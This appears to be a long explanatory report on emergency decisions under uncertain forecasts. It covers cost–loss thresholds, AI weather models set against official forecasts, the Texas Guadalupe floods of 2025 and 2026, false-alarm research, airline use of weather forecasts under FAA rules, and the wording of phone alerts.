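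The Austin/San Antonio office covers 33 Texas counties and has about 1,970 contacts on its email list. It can't assume that any of them has read an email sent at night, so when its advice is urgent, it also needs to reach someone by phone.

### The cost–loss rule

Economists and meteorologists have a simple rule for deciding when a probability is high enough to act on. Let *C* be the cost of acting, *L* the loss that acting would prevent, and *p* the probability of the hazard. Acting costs *C* whether or not the hazard comes. Not acting costs nothing if it stays away and *L* if it comes, which averages out at *p* × *L*. Acting is therefore cheaper on average when

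*p* × *L* > *C*, or *p* > *C* / *L*

Suppose moving 200 people out of a riverside trailer park for a night costs $50,000, and the county estimates that a flood would do $1 million in preventable harm, including injuries and deaths, if they stayed. The threshold for moving them is then a 5% chance of a flood ($50,000 / $1,000,000). If forecasters give an 8% chance, staying has an expected loss of $80,000, so the county should move them, even though the river probably won't flood.

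Now suppose that closing the schools costs $300,000 and would prevent $1.5 million of harm. The threshold for closing them is 20%, so the same 8% forecast justifies evacuating the trailer park but not closing the schools. A weather agency therefore can't choose one probability at which everybody should act.

The calculation goes wrong if the probability is badly calibrated. Suppose the county gets an 8% forecast on 100 nights, but the park floods on only three of them. Moving everyone on all 100 nights costs a total of $5 million, while leaving them there would have cost $3 million. The opposite error is worse in this example. If the forecast is 3% on 100 nights when the true chance is 8%, the county leaves people in the park and loses $8 million, when moving them would have cost $5 million.

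Several AI models forecast winds that are too weak, so they tend to cause this second error for wind damage. A manager can't correct this alone, but can ask the forecast office how often the hazard has occurred after the model gave a similar probability.

The rule depends on the value someone puts on lives, and doubling that value can nearly halve the threshold. It minimises average losses over many decisions, but a county may reasonably pay extra to avoid one catastrophe. It also assumes that people get out in time. If a late start means the move would prevent only half of the harm, the trailer park's threshold doubles to 10%. Waiting for a more certain forecast can therefore raise the probability needed to justify the move.

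### When an AI model and the official forecast disagree

In this example, whose figures are also illustrative, a coastal county has 42 hours before the first tropical-storm-force winds arrive. Evacuation takes 36 hours, costs $10 million and would prevent $40 million of harm if a dangerous storm surge hit, so the threshold for ordering it is 25%. The official track passes well to the west, and the forecast office puts the chance of a dangerous surge in the county at 15%. An AI ensemble brings the storm much closer, and 45% of its tracks would flood the county's coast.

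The county could **follow the official forecast**, holding off on evacuation for now and getting one more six-hourly forecast before its deadline. The case for this is stronger than track errors alone suggest, because neighbouring counties, the state and the bus companies are all planning around the official forecast. Its steadiness makes that easier, as Cangialosi and colleagues point out. But if the county waits for the official track to move, it may move too late for the county to evacuate.

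If the manager follows the AI model, the county evacuates now. DeepMind's model had the better Atlantic track record at this range in 2025, which gives this choice some support. Averaging the forecasters' 15% with the AI ensemble's 45% also gives a result above the 25% threshold if the ensemble gets more than a third of the weight (15 + 30 × ⅓ = 25). However, the forecasters had probably seen the AI tracks before they arrived at 15%, so averaging would count the same evidence twice. The 45% is also only a share of model runs, and perhaps nobody has checked such shares against past storms.

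**The county takes cheap, reversible steps.** It spends $300,000 on staff, buses, shelters and early help for people who can't drive. This cuts the time needed to evacuate from 36 hours to 30, so officials can wait for two more forecasts instead of one.

Suppose the true chance of flooding is 30% now and in 12 hours will be either 55% or 5%, with equal likelihood. Evacuating now costs $10 million. If the county prepares and waits, half the time it evacuates for $10 million; otherwise it stays and accepts an expected loss of $2 million. The average cost of waiting, including preparations, is $6.3 million.

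That saving disappears if the county has overestimated its road capacity. If leaving 12 hours later means the evacuation prevents only half the harm, the average cost of preparing and waiting rises to $11.8 million, more than the cost of leaving at once. Early steps are the best choice here only because they gain time, so the manager needs to know how much time they gain. In practice, 12 hours rarely removes that much uncertainty, which is another reason not to count on the next forecast.

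Emergency managers can also take early steps based on the official forecast before its track moves. During Hurricane Isaias, the watch covered Destin while the official track was still west of the city.

### Whom to telephone and what to log

The manager should first call the lead forecaster on duty at the local office and ask for the chance of surge above a certain height on a certain road by a certain hour. The manager should also ask whether that estimate already takes the AI tracks into account and what new evidence would change it. These questions are better than asking whether the AI model is right, because nobody knows that yet.

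The next calls go to the official who can order an evacuation, the state's duty officer and the counties that share the evacuation roads. Hospitals, care homes and camps should also hear early, because they take longest to move or are most at risk. Each contact needs a deputy and a phone number that someone answers at any hour.

The log can be short:

- the time, the official forecast in force, and the model run that disagreed with it
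- the probability the forecaster gave, and the threshold for each step
- what the manager decided, and who approved it
- whom the manager called, and whether they answered
- the latest time at which the next decision can still work

The last entry is the easiest to leave out and probably the most useful, because without it emergency managers can keep waiting for the next forecast until there is no time left to evacuate.

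### Emergency managers' own use of AI forecasts

Most American emergency managers in hurricane-prone areas already use AI forecasts indirectly, because the official forecast draws on them. This began only in 2025, so managers have had little time to learn from the results.

Researchers have written much less about how emergency managers use AI weather models than about how forecasters do, and the studies of forecasters are a poor guide to how managers will use them. A hurricane forecaster sees a model succeed and fail on many storms a year, while a county manager may face one serious hurricane in a decade and is likely to remember the model by how it did on that storm. Until there is better evidence, an alarming AI track is a good reason to telephone the forecast office and start inexpensive preparations, but a reassuring one is not a reason to cancel anything while an official watch or warning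 is in force.

### Do false alarms make people ignore warnings?

Emergency managers who act at a 5% threshold will be wrong most of the time, and officials worry that people will stop listening to warnings. Tornado warnings are the best-studied case because about three-quarters of those issued in the United States are false alarms.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes in areas with different false alarm ratios. It found that expected deaths were 12–29% higher where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, other things being equal. The study measured casualties but not whether anyone had ignored a warning.

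For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) telephoned 804 people after 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings between 2008 and 2010, usually within a few weeks, and asked what they had done. People in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have taken protective action. The published coefficients imply that a ten-point rise in a county's ratio was associated with about 18% lower odds of taking any protective action, and about 39% lower odds of sheltering instead of doing nothing.

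*Cry Wolf Effect* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed 4,162 residents of 12 southeastern states online in 2016. A county's actual false alarm ratio did not predict whether people had acted on a tornado alert. People who believed false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted, which the researchers call puzzling. One possible reason is that people who take shelter every time notice more often that no tornado came.

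Part of the disagreement may arise because false alarm ratios varied little across the counties where Lim and colleagues' respondents lived, which makes an effect harder to detect. The ratios averaged 87–88%, and about 30% of respondents lived where every tornado warning in five years had been false. But this can't easily explain the whole gap. Their standard errors allow for a fall in the odds of at most about 3% per ten points in one pair of surveys and 6% in the other, well short of 18%. The two results are compatible only if the effect levels off once nearly every warning is false, or if the studies differed in some other way.

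The two studies differed in other ways too. Alerts to mobile phones became common between them. Trainor and colleagues asked about one recent event, while Lim and colleagues relied on people's memory of an earlier tornado alert and counted collecting supplies as action. But the 2015 study by Trainor and colleagues covered only 17 places, so any other difference between those places, such as the strength of the tornado, could look like an effect of false alarms. Only 11% of the households they tried to survey took part, all by landline, and they urge "significant caution".

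Both teams found that people didn't know their local false alarm ratio. Respondents to the 2016 surveys estimated it at 39% on average, less than half the true figure. If false alarms do change behaviour, it's probably not because people keep count of them.

The UCL Warning Research Centre (2023) tells practitioners that high false alarm ratios make warnings less effective over time, a stronger claim than these studies support. Hurricanes may be different, as Trainor and colleagues cite earlier research that found no cry-wolf effect for hurricanes or floods. Giving people a probability may also help. LeClerc and Joslyn at the University of Washington found that people trusted and followed winter weather warnings more when the warnings included one, according to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015).

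A manager who still worries about false alarms can include their harm in the rule. If each false alarm does future harm *F*, the threshold becomes (*C* + *F*) / (*L* + *F*). For the trailer park, a harm of $20,000 raises the threshold from 5% to about 7%. Each false alarm would have to do almost $190,000 of harm, nearly four times the cost of the move, to justify waiting for a 20% chance. Nothing in the tornado research suggests an effect that large for one night's evacuation.

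### The Texas floods of July 2025

On 4 July 2025 a flash flood on the Guadalupe River in the Texas Hill Country killed 139 people, according to *What another Texas flood revealed about the state's warning system* (Mallonee, 2026). Most of them died in Kerr County. The weather service had warned of flooding well before the river rose at Hunt, the first town with a gauge downstream of the worst-hit camp.

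Most of this timeline comes from the Office of Inspector General. The morning briefing is from WeatherNation's *Timeline*.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 3 July, morning | Forecasters brief emergency managers on the flash flood risk |
| 1:18 p.m. | Flood watch for eight counties, including Kerr |
| 4 July, 1:14 a.m. | First flash flood warning, with an alert to phones |
| About 3:00 a.m. | The river reaches flood stage at Hunt |
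| 3:33 a.m. | River flood warning for Kerrville, a type that sends no phone alert |
| From 3:38 a.m. | Forecasters telephone the county's emergency coordinator and sheriff's office without success |
| 4:03 a.m. | Flash flood emergency, the most urgent level, for the Hunt area |
| 4:32 a.m. | Forecasters reach the sheriff's office |
| 5:10 a.m. | The gauge at Hunt gives its last reading, 37.5 feet |
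| 5:34 a.m. | Flash flood emergency for the river from Hunt through Kerrville |
| About 6:00 a.m. | The river reaches flood stage at Kerrville |
| 6:19 a.m. | Forecasters reach the emergency coordinator |

Hunt had 106 minutes' notice, compared with the weather service's goal of 65. Kerrville, less than ten miles downstream, had 26 minutes. Camp Mystic, a girls' summer camp, is about five miles upstream of Hunt on a fork of the river with no gauges, so it probably had less notice than Hunt.

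NOAA objected to judging its performance at single places. It said that the goal applies to an average, and that the local office had averaged 99 minutes of notice across 43 flash floods that week. The inspector general replied that an average hides the towns that got little notice. NOAA has a point about judging an office over several years, but the average was irrelevant to somebody in Kerrville that morning.

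#### Why the warnings produced so little action

On 3 July, Kerrville's emergency coordinator received a daily brief that predicted only minor river flooding and a slight risk of flash flooding, according to The Texas Tribune's *As the floods hit, Kerrville officials’ messages show lack of information* (2025). Texts among the city's officials increased sharply only at about 5:30 a.m. the next morning, more than four hours after the first flash flood warning.

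During the night, the direct channels failed too. The forecast office emailed its partners at 2:45 a.m., when most people are asleep, and not all Kerr County officials had an NWSChat account. The forecasters wanted to know what was happening upstream, where they had no gauge, but their calls went unanswered, which left both them and the county without information they needed. The forecasters raised the warning to an emergency at 4:03 on radar and rain gauge data alone.

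CBS News' *Timeline shows when emergency alerts warned of Texas flood disaster* counted 22 weather service warnings for the area, but many residents said they had received no alert on their phones or had not understood how serious the situation was. The Texas Tribune (2025) suggested that people may have had no signal, switched alerts off or been asleep. It added that many could have walked to higher ground in the dark if they had known.

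KSAT (2025) reported that when Rob Kelly, the county judge (in Texas, the head of county government), was asked why nobody evacuated the area on Thursday evening, he replied, "We didn't know this flood was coming." That is a reasonable defence for not evacuating the whole county, because an evacuation would have put thousands of people on wet roads at night, and most of the county was never going to flood. But nobody needed to know that a flood was coming to justify moving children from riverside cabins to higher ground, or keeping one adult awake with a weather radio. Even a 1% chance of a flood is enough to justify steps that take very little effort and could save dozens of lives.

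#### What the inquiries found

A 115-page investigation for the Texas Legislature criticised Camp Mystic's emergency planning (Gainey, 2026, *Report heading to Texas leaders cites Camp Mystic emergency planning failures*). Twenty-five campers and two counsellors died at the camp. Lawmakers said they had already passed laws to fix all but one of the faults the investigation found (Nogueras Ramos, 2026, *Texas lawmakers issue final Camp Mystic investigative report*).

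Texas lawmakers have not addressed training for the officials who receive the warnings. Foxhall (2026) reported in *A year after deadly floods, Texas lawmakers haven’t addressed training* that the state's emergency management chief has repeatedly asked for a minimum standard for local coordinators, but that a bill proposed after the flood failed. This seems a serious omission, because much of the failure in Kerr County occurred between the forecast office and the people who could have acted on its advice.

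#### The second flood

The Guadalupe flooded again on 16 July 2026. Kerrville opened its emergency operations centre at about 2 a.m., roughly an hour before the weather service declared a flash flood emergency (Amestoy, *How Thursday unfolded*). By 8 a.m. the city had nearly finished evacuating the area around one creek. *Key differences spared Texas lives in second straight July flood* (Martinez, Foxhall and Ashby, 2026) reported two confirmed deaths across the region the next day. Weather officials said they had issued warnings in the same way as in 2025. Residents and responders said they had more tools, and one resident thought people took the alerts more seriously.

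The new preparations probably contributed to the lower death toll, but the river at Hunt also peaked at 20.5 feet, far below the 2025 reading, and the rain came in several rounds over days instead of one burst at night. The new tools didn't work for everyone. Mallonee describes how Paul Welch, who lives by the river near Comfort, checked radar and a new river-monitoring website until midnight and went to bed reassured. Four hours later, after the river four miles upstream had risen 25 feet, a neighbour telephoned and told him to get out, as the same neighbour had done the year before.

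### Staff shortages at forecast offices

When the 2025 flood struck, six of the 27 posts at the Austin/San Antonio office were vacant. Three had become vacant that May, when staff left under federal incentives to shrink the workforce. One of the three who left was the warning coordination meteorologist, whose main job is to work with local officials. At the river forecast centre that supports the office, three of the four senior hydrologist posts were vacant.

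Staff told the inspector general that the vacancies did not affect their forecasts, warnings or support that night. The record largely supports this for the forecasts and warnings. The office kept two forecasters on past the end of their shifts, and two lead meteorologists covered the hours from 2 a.m. to 7 a.m. Both said afterwards that this was enough. However, they were judging their own work, and the weather service had not assessed the risks from the vacancies.

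The vacancy's effect on advice is harder to rule out. A coordination meteorologist does most of the useful work months before an emergency, by finding out which officials lack a chat account and which don't answer the phone at night. The post had been empty for only about two months, so the vacancy may not explain the gaps in Kerr County. Staff did warn that a long vacancy would weaken their ties with local officials. The office filled the post in November 2025.

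AI models could free some forecasters' time for this work, but only if agencies keep the posts and don't use cheaper forecasts as a reason to cut staff. The inspector general has opened a separate review of whether staffing levels and hiring limits at field offices nationwide have weakened forecasts, warnings and advice in dangerous weather.

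## How airlines use official, private and AI forecasts

Like emergency managers, airlines have to act on uncertain forecasts, but they do so before every flight and under much stricter rules. US law sets out who decides whether a flight leaves and which weather information they may use. It also lets an airline use its own forecasts for safety decisions if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, has approved its method for producing them.

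### Who decides whether a flight leaves

A scheduled US airline flight can depart only if its captain and a dispatcher on the ground agree. The captain commands the aircraft, and the dispatcher plans the route and fuel and follows the flight until it lands. The FAA's *Responsibility for operational control* (2014) makes them jointly responsible for planning, delaying and releasing the flight. If either thinks the flight can't continue safely as planned, the dispatcher must cancel or change it.

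This check is weaker than it looks when both people rely on the same forecast, because a forecast error can mislead them both. Automation bias could also affect both.

Dispatchers must hold an FAA certificate, which requires training and tests of knowledge and skill. Charter airlines can instead use staff they have authorised to release flights. During the pandemic, the FAA let dispatchers at a few airlines work from home, but Congress banned this in 2024. The FAA's *Prohibition of Remote Dispatching* (2026) would write the ban into aviation rules, with an exception for emergencies that put a dispatch centre out of action. The agency knew of no accidents linked to home dispatching.

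### Which weather information airlines may use

Aviation rules distinguish a weather report, which describes current conditions at an airport, from a forecast. For flights within the 48 contiguous states, reports must come from the National Weather Service or a source it approves. As of February 2026, the FAA required airlines to use forecasts based on those reports or from another source approved for the purpose. Airlines also need an approved system for getting information about hazards such as turbulence, thunderstorms and wind shear.

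The FAA lists each airline's permitted weather sources in the airline's operations specifications, a document that sets the conditions under which it may fly. The FAA's *OpSpec A010, Aviation Weather Information* (2022) gives a sample list that includes military forecasters, foreign weather offices and, for hazards, reports from pilots of similar aircraft.

A private company can reformat a National Weather Service forecast for an airline without special approval. If the company substantially changes the content, the airline can use the result only under an Enhanced Weather Information System (EWINS), according to the FAA's *Safety of Flight*. The manual also warns pilots that experimental products and raw model data on government websites may be unsuitable for flight planning.

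These rules may soon change. The National Weather Service stopped issuing the airport reports years ago, so the FAA's *Flexibility Enhancements of Weather Reporting Systems* (2026) proposes that the FAA issue them and approve other sources. The FAA says this would not affect the requirements for forecasts. But the proposed text for scheduled airlines would no longer require forecasts to be based on approved reports, only that they come from the National Weather Service or a source the FAA approves. This could make it easier to approve an AI forecast that starts from a global analysis of the atmosphere. The FAA had not finalized this rule or the dispatching rule by mid-September 2026, according to its list of *Recently Published Rulemaking Documents* (2026).

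The proposal would also give the FAA more freedom to accept "analyzed weather", which can include a model's estimate of current conditions where a sensor is missing or broken. Some operators already use one such product, the Real-Time Mesoscale Analysis, when automatic sensors fail. Wilder (2026) reported in *FAA Revises Real-time Weather Analysis Guidance* that the FAA updated its requirements for these operators in May 2026. An FAA safety panel had concluded in 2024 that the risks of analyzed weather would be low with suitable precautions, and that no monitoring plan was necessary. That conclusion seems too relaxed for an estimate that replaces a measurement.

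### How an airline gets its own forecasts approved

A 2012 draft of the FAA's *Enhanced Weather Information Systems*, written for the agency's inspectors, explains the approval process in detail. The FAA later announced changes to the same chapter, so the current requirements may differ. Under the draft, the process works as follows:

1. The airline applies in writing. It sends the inspector a manual describing the whole system, and the résumés of key staff at any outside company that will supply forecasts.
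2. It shows that its people are qualified. Meteorologists need a degree in the subject or documented military experience, and they must pass initial training and a refresher every 12 months. Pilots and dispatchers must also learn how to use each product, and what to do when two forecasts conflict, before they use any of them.
3. It lists its data sources. The manual names every source of reports and forecasts, and the forecasters must have climate records for each airport they cover.
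4. It sets out its forecast procedures. These include an example of each product with its limitations, and arrangements for monitoring and updating forecasts continuously.
5. It explains how forecasts will reach the people who need them. The airline must test how well its communications work, and attach each forecast it uses to the flight's release papers.
6. It checks its own accuracy. Staff record every forecast, compare it with the weather that followed and correct any faults they find.
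7. The inspector approves or rejects the system. Later changes also need approval, and the FAA must withdraw its approval if the airline does not fix a serious deficiency promptly.

Dispatchers with extra training may also issue a forecast for a single flight, even to an airport that has no published forecast. In that case, the dispatcher must have a current forecast for the surrounding area and at least three consecutive weather reports from the previous four hours.

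The accuracy check is the weakest part of the draft. It requires only that forecasts "generally agree" with the actual weather, and sets no minimum score for any hazard. Inspectors also can't require a scheduled airline to keep its accuracy reports for more than three months. That may be long enough to find a fault in fog forecasts at a busy airport, but it's far too short to judge forecasts of volcanic ash.

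### Can an airline overrule the government forecast?

In a 2023 presentation, *Delta Meteorology and Pacific Operations*, Weston, then a lead meteorologist at Delta Air Lines, told a National Weather Service audience that EWINS approval "is what allows us to override the National Weather Service forecast". Under the FAA's more restrictive draft, an airline with its own forecast must still consider all available reports and forecasts. If they conflict, the airline must be able to show that together they indicate the weather will be good enough to land when the flight arrives.

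Suppose a flight needs half a mile of visibility to land. The government forecast predicts a quarter of a mile in fog when the flight arrives, and the airline's own forecast predicts one mile. To use the airline's forecast, the dispatcher needs a reason beyond the fact that it allows the flight to leave, such as new reports that the fog is clearing earlier than the government forecaster expected. The airline must keep both forecasts with the flight's papers and be ready to justify its choice to the FAA.

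The FAA wants to prevent "forecast shopping", where an airline picks whichever forecast suits it best. Airlines have an incentive to do this because cancelling a flight costs money immediately, while a slightly optimistic forecast usually does no harm. But its draft lets each airline write its own rules for weighing conflicting forecasts, so preventing forecast shopping depends largely on how carefully the inspector reads those rules.

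### Delta's meteorologists

Delta employs 28 meteorologists and describes them as the largest in-house team at any US airline. They work around the clock in the Atlanta operations centre, close to the dispatchers and planners who use their forecasts.

One group forecasts the weather at nine hubs four times a day, each time for the next 30 hours. Delta uses National Weather Service forecasts for most other airports. These forecasts affect how much fuel a flight carries. According to Weston, Atlanta can land more than 130 aircraft an hour when pilots can see the plane ahead. In low cloud, air traffic controllers space aircraft further apart, so the dispatcher may need to add fuel for circling or for flying to another airport.

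The group also issues a five-day outlook for the hubs. If a storm is likely to disrupt an airport, it adds hourly forecasts, which 50 to 75 airports may have during bad weather. In 2023 Delta's thresholds for adding them were four inches of snow in the north, two in the central states and any snow in the Southeast. These thresholds make sense because an inch of snow causes far more trouble at an airport with little equipment to clear it.

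The other group forecasts hazards in the air and draws them on a map as "threat plots", with three levels:

| Level | Examples |
|---|---|
| Avoid | Severe turbulence, severe icing, volcanic ash cloud |
| Alert | Moderate turbulence, thunderstorms, volcanic eruption |
| Advisory | Light to moderate turbulence, wind shear along a front |

A new plot appears immediately on the dispatchers' screens. Software also sends it to any flight whose route crosses the area, an hour before the aircraft gets there. The meteorologist decides where the hazard is, and the software only delivers the message.

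Delta's forecasters soon learn whether their turbulence forecasts were right, because aircraft send automatic reports. On 24 May 2023, only about half of Delta's fleet had the equipment, but those aircraft sent 49,913 reports, 6,854 of which recorded turbulence. A hurricane forecaster might not get that many results in an entire career.

Delta's own forecasts can also make a flight harder to operate. Twin-engine aircraft crossing an ocean must stay within a set flying time of an airport where they could land. The plan for one Pacific flight relied on Cold Bay, Alaska, until Delta's meteorologists issued a forecast that ruled it out. The dispatcher replaced it with Midway Island, but this left a small part of the route too far from a usable airport, so the dispatcher moved the route a few degrees south.

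### United and The Weather Company

United Airlines buys much of this work from The Weather Company, which owns the Weather Channel. The company's meteorologists work in United's operations centre and help its staff interpret the weather. The Weather Company also supplies a turbulence tool for pilots and an automatic system that sends hazard alerts to the cockpit, as AirlineGeeks' *United Renews Contract With Weather Forecaster* reported in March 2026. The two companies have worked together for more than 15 years.

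The Weather Company promotes the service with a story about thunderstorms at Chicago O'Hare in summer 2025. On a Sunday evening, its meteorologists warned an unnamed airline about storms the following afternoon, giving it almost a day to plan cancellations and choose airports for diverted flights. On Monday, they forecast hour by hour which approach routes the storms would block. The airline still had delays and diversions. The company's account of the work is plausible, but it isn't evidence of how much the service helped, because it doesn't compare the disruption with that at an airline without the service.

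Two of the company's other claims also need qualification. It calls itself the world's most accurate forecaster based on a study it commissioned, which covered weather forecasts in general from 2021 to 2024. *Weather Forecast Services* also advertises "FAA-certified EWINS" meteorologists. Under the FAA's draft, approval belongs to a particular airline, so a weather company cannot take it from one customer to the next. The airline remains responsible for the system even if it buys every forecast.

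### Where AI comes in

None of these accounts from Delta, United and The Weather Company mentions an AI weather model. Their meteorologists may still look at AI forecasts, since several agencies publish them openly. Like emergency managers, airlines use AI indirectly through official forecasts.

AI models are probably most useful to airlines for planning several days ahead. If a hurricane may reach Florida on Friday, an accurate forecast of its track on Tuesday helps an airline decide where to move its aircraft and crews. Today's global AI models are less suited to predicting whether fog will clear from a runway by 7 a.m., because many of them forecast in six-hour steps on a coarse grid.

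How closely the FAA would examine an AI model depends on how the airline used it. Weston explained that if Delta uses a weather source to meet FAA rules, it must add that source to its EWINS manual and operations specifications. Delta would need approval for an AI model that produced the turbulence plots directly. It's less clear whether it would need approval if a meteorologist consulted the model and then drew the plot by hand. A fully automatic forecast would not fit the 2012 draft, which defines EWINS forecasts as the work of trained meteorologists or dispatchers.

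### The ash cloud over Japan

Volcanic ash can stop jet engines, so it is a severe test of a private forecast. In 1982 ash shut down all four engines of a British Airways 747 over Indonesia, and the crew glided until they could restart them. Official Volcanic Ash Advisory Centres now forecast where ash will spread.

Weston described a case in which Delta disagreed with one of these centres. Mount Aso, in southern Japan, erupted at about 0600 UTC. The official advisory showed ash up to about 39,000 feet moving north-east over every airport Delta served in Japan. These included Tokyo, which had 13 flights arriving and 10 departing within a few hours of the eruption.

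Delta's meteorologists looked at satellite images and an ash dispersion forecast, concluded that the ash would stay south of those airports, and drew their threat plots accordingly. Delta's flights from the United States to Japan left on time. Six hours later, the next official advisory also placed the ash farther south.

Delta could still change a flight's destination after departure, which reduced the risk of setting off. A flight from the United States to Tokyo takes about ten hours or more, so one that left soon after the eruption would still have been over the Pacific when the new advisory came out. If the ash had kept moving towards Tokyo, the dispatcher could have sent the flight elsewhere.

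The case shows that a private forecast can improve on an official one, but Delta chose the example. Weston gave no date for the eruption and did not report how often Delta's ash forecasts had been wrong. The later advisory is itself a forecast, so it doesn't prove where the ash went.

As with the Gulf Coast snow forecast, a single success picked after the fact is almost no evidence of reliability. An airline would need about 300 independent successes in a row to be 95% confident that its ash forecasts fail less than 1% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). No airline disagrees with the official ash forecast that often. A fairer test would be to list every disagreement, including those where the airline was more cautious, and compare both forecasts with satellite measurements of the ash.

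### New rules for AI in aviation

Europe has gone further than the United States in writing aviation rules for AI. In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed detailed requirements for trustworthy AI, linked to the EU's AI Act. They cover AI that assists a person and AI that works with a person as a team, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). A model that highlights likely turbulence for a meteorologist would probably count as assistance, while a system that works out a new route with a dispatcher might count as teamwork.

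EASA's proposal covers transparency, human oversight and safety throughout a system's life, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. It is a general framework, and EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply it to particular areas of aviation. Whether an airline's AI weather forecast must meet the requirements will depend on that second proposal. In September 2026 EASA (2026) still presented the framework as a proposal and described its approach as "human-centred, risk-based and life-cycle oriented".

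EASA has also surveyed opinions on eight hypothetical uses of AI in aviation. Respondents gave an average acceptance score of 4.4 out of 7 and worried that people's skills would decline, according to Airport Industry-News' *EASA releases research survey on AI ethics in aviation*. Most wanted regulators to supervise the technology closely.

The FAA's two proposals of May 2026 would keep certified dispatchers in inspected centres and give the agency more power over which weather sources it approves. Neither proposal is an AI rule. If they take effect, an AI forecast would face human oversight mainly because of who uses it, with no separate test of the model.

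### What carries over to public warnings

Weather apps lack many of the safeguards that make private forecasts acceptable in aviation. Dispatchers have learned what to do when forecasts conflict, while an app user may first see such a conflict during a hurricane. US app companies can use any model, whereas an airline's sources are on an approved list. Airlines must also keep the forecasts behind each decision, which lets inspectors find out later what went wrong. No equivalent US rule requires app companies to keep a record of what they showed users before a flood.

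It is impossible to train the whole public like airline dispatchers, and nobody can forbid people at home from comparing forecasts and choosing the one they prefer. For example, a family that doesn't want to evacuate can check three apps and believe the one with the mildest forecast.

The forecaster's duties would be easier to transfer to app companies. A company could list its sources, save every forecast it publishes for dangerous weather, and compare those forecasts with what happened. It could also have a meteorologist review cases where its forecast was much milder than the official warning. None of this requires expertise from the user. But it would cost money, and small developers might respond by showing only the official forecast, which may not be a bad outcome for dangerous weather.

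Airlines' right to overrule an official warning should not extend to households using weather apps. Delta could act on a milder ash forecast because trained people had checked the evidence and its flights could still turn back. A household that stays on the coast because an app shows the storm turning away may be unable to leave six hours later because the road out is flooded.

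## Writing a warning people can act on

Unlike airline dispatchers, most people who receive a storm warning have no training in interpreting forecasts. At night, the alert may have just woken them, so they need to understand the danger and what to do about it within seconds. Researchers largely agree on what a warning should contain, but they know much less about which wording gets people to act in a real storm, because most of their experiments ask people to imagine one.

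### What a warning should contain

The standard list comes from the American disaster researchers Dennis Mileti and John Sorensen, who published it in 1990. Sutton, Olson and Waugh (2023), in *The Warning Lexicon*, used it to build a collection of ready-made phrases for phone alerts. A complete warning has five parts:

- the source, meaning who is sending it
- the hazard and its consequences for people
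- the location of the danger
- the protective action to take
- the time by which people should start and finish that action

FEMA (2019) advises officials to put the source first in a short alert and to describe the area by streets and landmarks that most people know. It also recommends saying that people outside the area need not act. This takes about forty characters, but if the alert leaves it out, people whose streets won't flood may go out on the roads.

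*A decade of wireless emergency alerts* examined 6,080 phone alerts that American officials sent between 2012 and 2022 and found that only 8.5% included all five parts. Officials left out the source and the time most often.

One reason is that alert writers usually work under pressure. More than 1,200 people have attended FEMA's training sessions on alert writing since 2020, and only about 10% said they had prepared short messages in advance, according to *The Warning Lexicon*. The paper is meant to help by providing 93 statements about impacts and 112 protective actions, covering 48 hazards. It draws on 470 message templates from eight American metropolitan areas, and 15 hazard experts checked the contents.

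### One flood in 90 and 360 characters

US phone alerts were limited to 90 characters until 2019, when the limit rose to 360. Some older phones can still show only the 90-character version.

Suppose it is 2 a.m. and a flash flood is coming down Mill Creek, in an imaginary Alder County. Cabins and campsites line the creek. The only road out crosses it, but anyone can reach high ground on foot in five minutes. A weak short alert might read:

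> Flash flood warning for portions of Alder County. Take cover. Avoid low-lying areas.

This message uses 84 characters and gives no source or time. "Portions of Alder County" could mean anywhere in the county. "Take cover" is dangerous advice here, because a camper might think it means staying in the cabin. The *At-a-Glance Guide for Creating Wireless Emergency Alerts (WEAs)* (2015) also warns against "take cover" and "avoid low lying areas", because Deaf people who use American Sign Language may not easily understand such idioms.

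A better version uses 89 characters:

> Alder County Sheriff: FLASH FLOOD on Mill Creek NOW. Walk to higher ground. Do not drive.

It still has no room for the consequences or for exactly who should leave. With 360 characters, the sheriff can include both, but the extra space doesn't guarantee a better message. This one has 335 characters:

> The National Weather Service has issued a Flash Flood Warning for parts of Alder County. Radar indicates 3 to 5 inches of rain, with rates near 2 inches per hour. Flash flooding is happening now or is expected to begin shortly. People in low-lying areas should take precautions and monitor conditions. We will issue further statements as needed.

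Every sentence could be true, and a meteorologist would find it useful. A camper would learn how hard it had rained but not whether to get out of bed. The same space can hold this, in 339 characters:

> Alder County Sheriff: A FLASH FLOOD is moving down Mill Creek from Pine Road to Route 9. Water can cover cabins and campsites within minutes and sweep away people and cars. If you are between the creek and Oak Street, WALK to higher ground NOW. Do not drive. Wake others. People uphill of Oak Street do not need to leave. Next update by 3:00 AM.

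Both improved messages follow the order that *The Warning Lexicon* recommends for their length. The time comes before the action in the shortest messages, but the action comes first in 360-character messages.

Official advice isn't entirely consistent. The 2015 guide discourages the phrase "low lying areas", but the flash flood phrases that Sutton and colleagues published in 2023 include "IF IN A LOW-LYING AREA, move to higher ground". Naming a street, such as Oak Street, avoids the problem, but the writer has to know which streets are at risk. Sutton and colleagues note that nobody has tested their example templates on the public, and that some may exceed 360 characters.

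In practice, the National Weather Service sends the phone alert for a flash flood warning. A second alert from the sheriff is worthwhile only if it adds something, such as an instruction to leave particular streets. Some of the experts who reviewed the collection worried that local officials would send people too many alerts by repeating the weather service's.

### How people respond

People rarely go straight from reading a warning to acting on it. They have to receive it, understand it, believe it and decide that it applies to them, and many then look for confirmation before doing anything. Each step can fail separately:

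| Step | How it can fail | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Receive | The phone is off, or the alert is in a language the person can't read | Several channels and languages |
| Understand | The person doesn't know the terms | Common words, no acronyms |
| Believe | The sender is unfamiliar, or another message disagrees | A local, trusted source and the same facts everywhere |
| Personalise | "That's for people by the river, not me" | Named streets and specific consequences |
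| Confirm | The person spends twenty minutes searching for more | A complete message and the time of the next update |
| Act | The person doesn't know how, or can't | One action that is possible at that hour |

Good wording can help little with the first step and most with the fourth, because people can understand and believe a county-wide warning and still assume it's about somebody else.

People reasonably want to confirm a warning before acting on it. If an alert tells them to leave home at 2 a.m., most will want to look outside or call a neighbour first. On the Guadalupe in July 2026, Paul Welch got out because a neighbour called him. But a flash flood may leave no time for checking, so the message should already include answers to the obvious questions.

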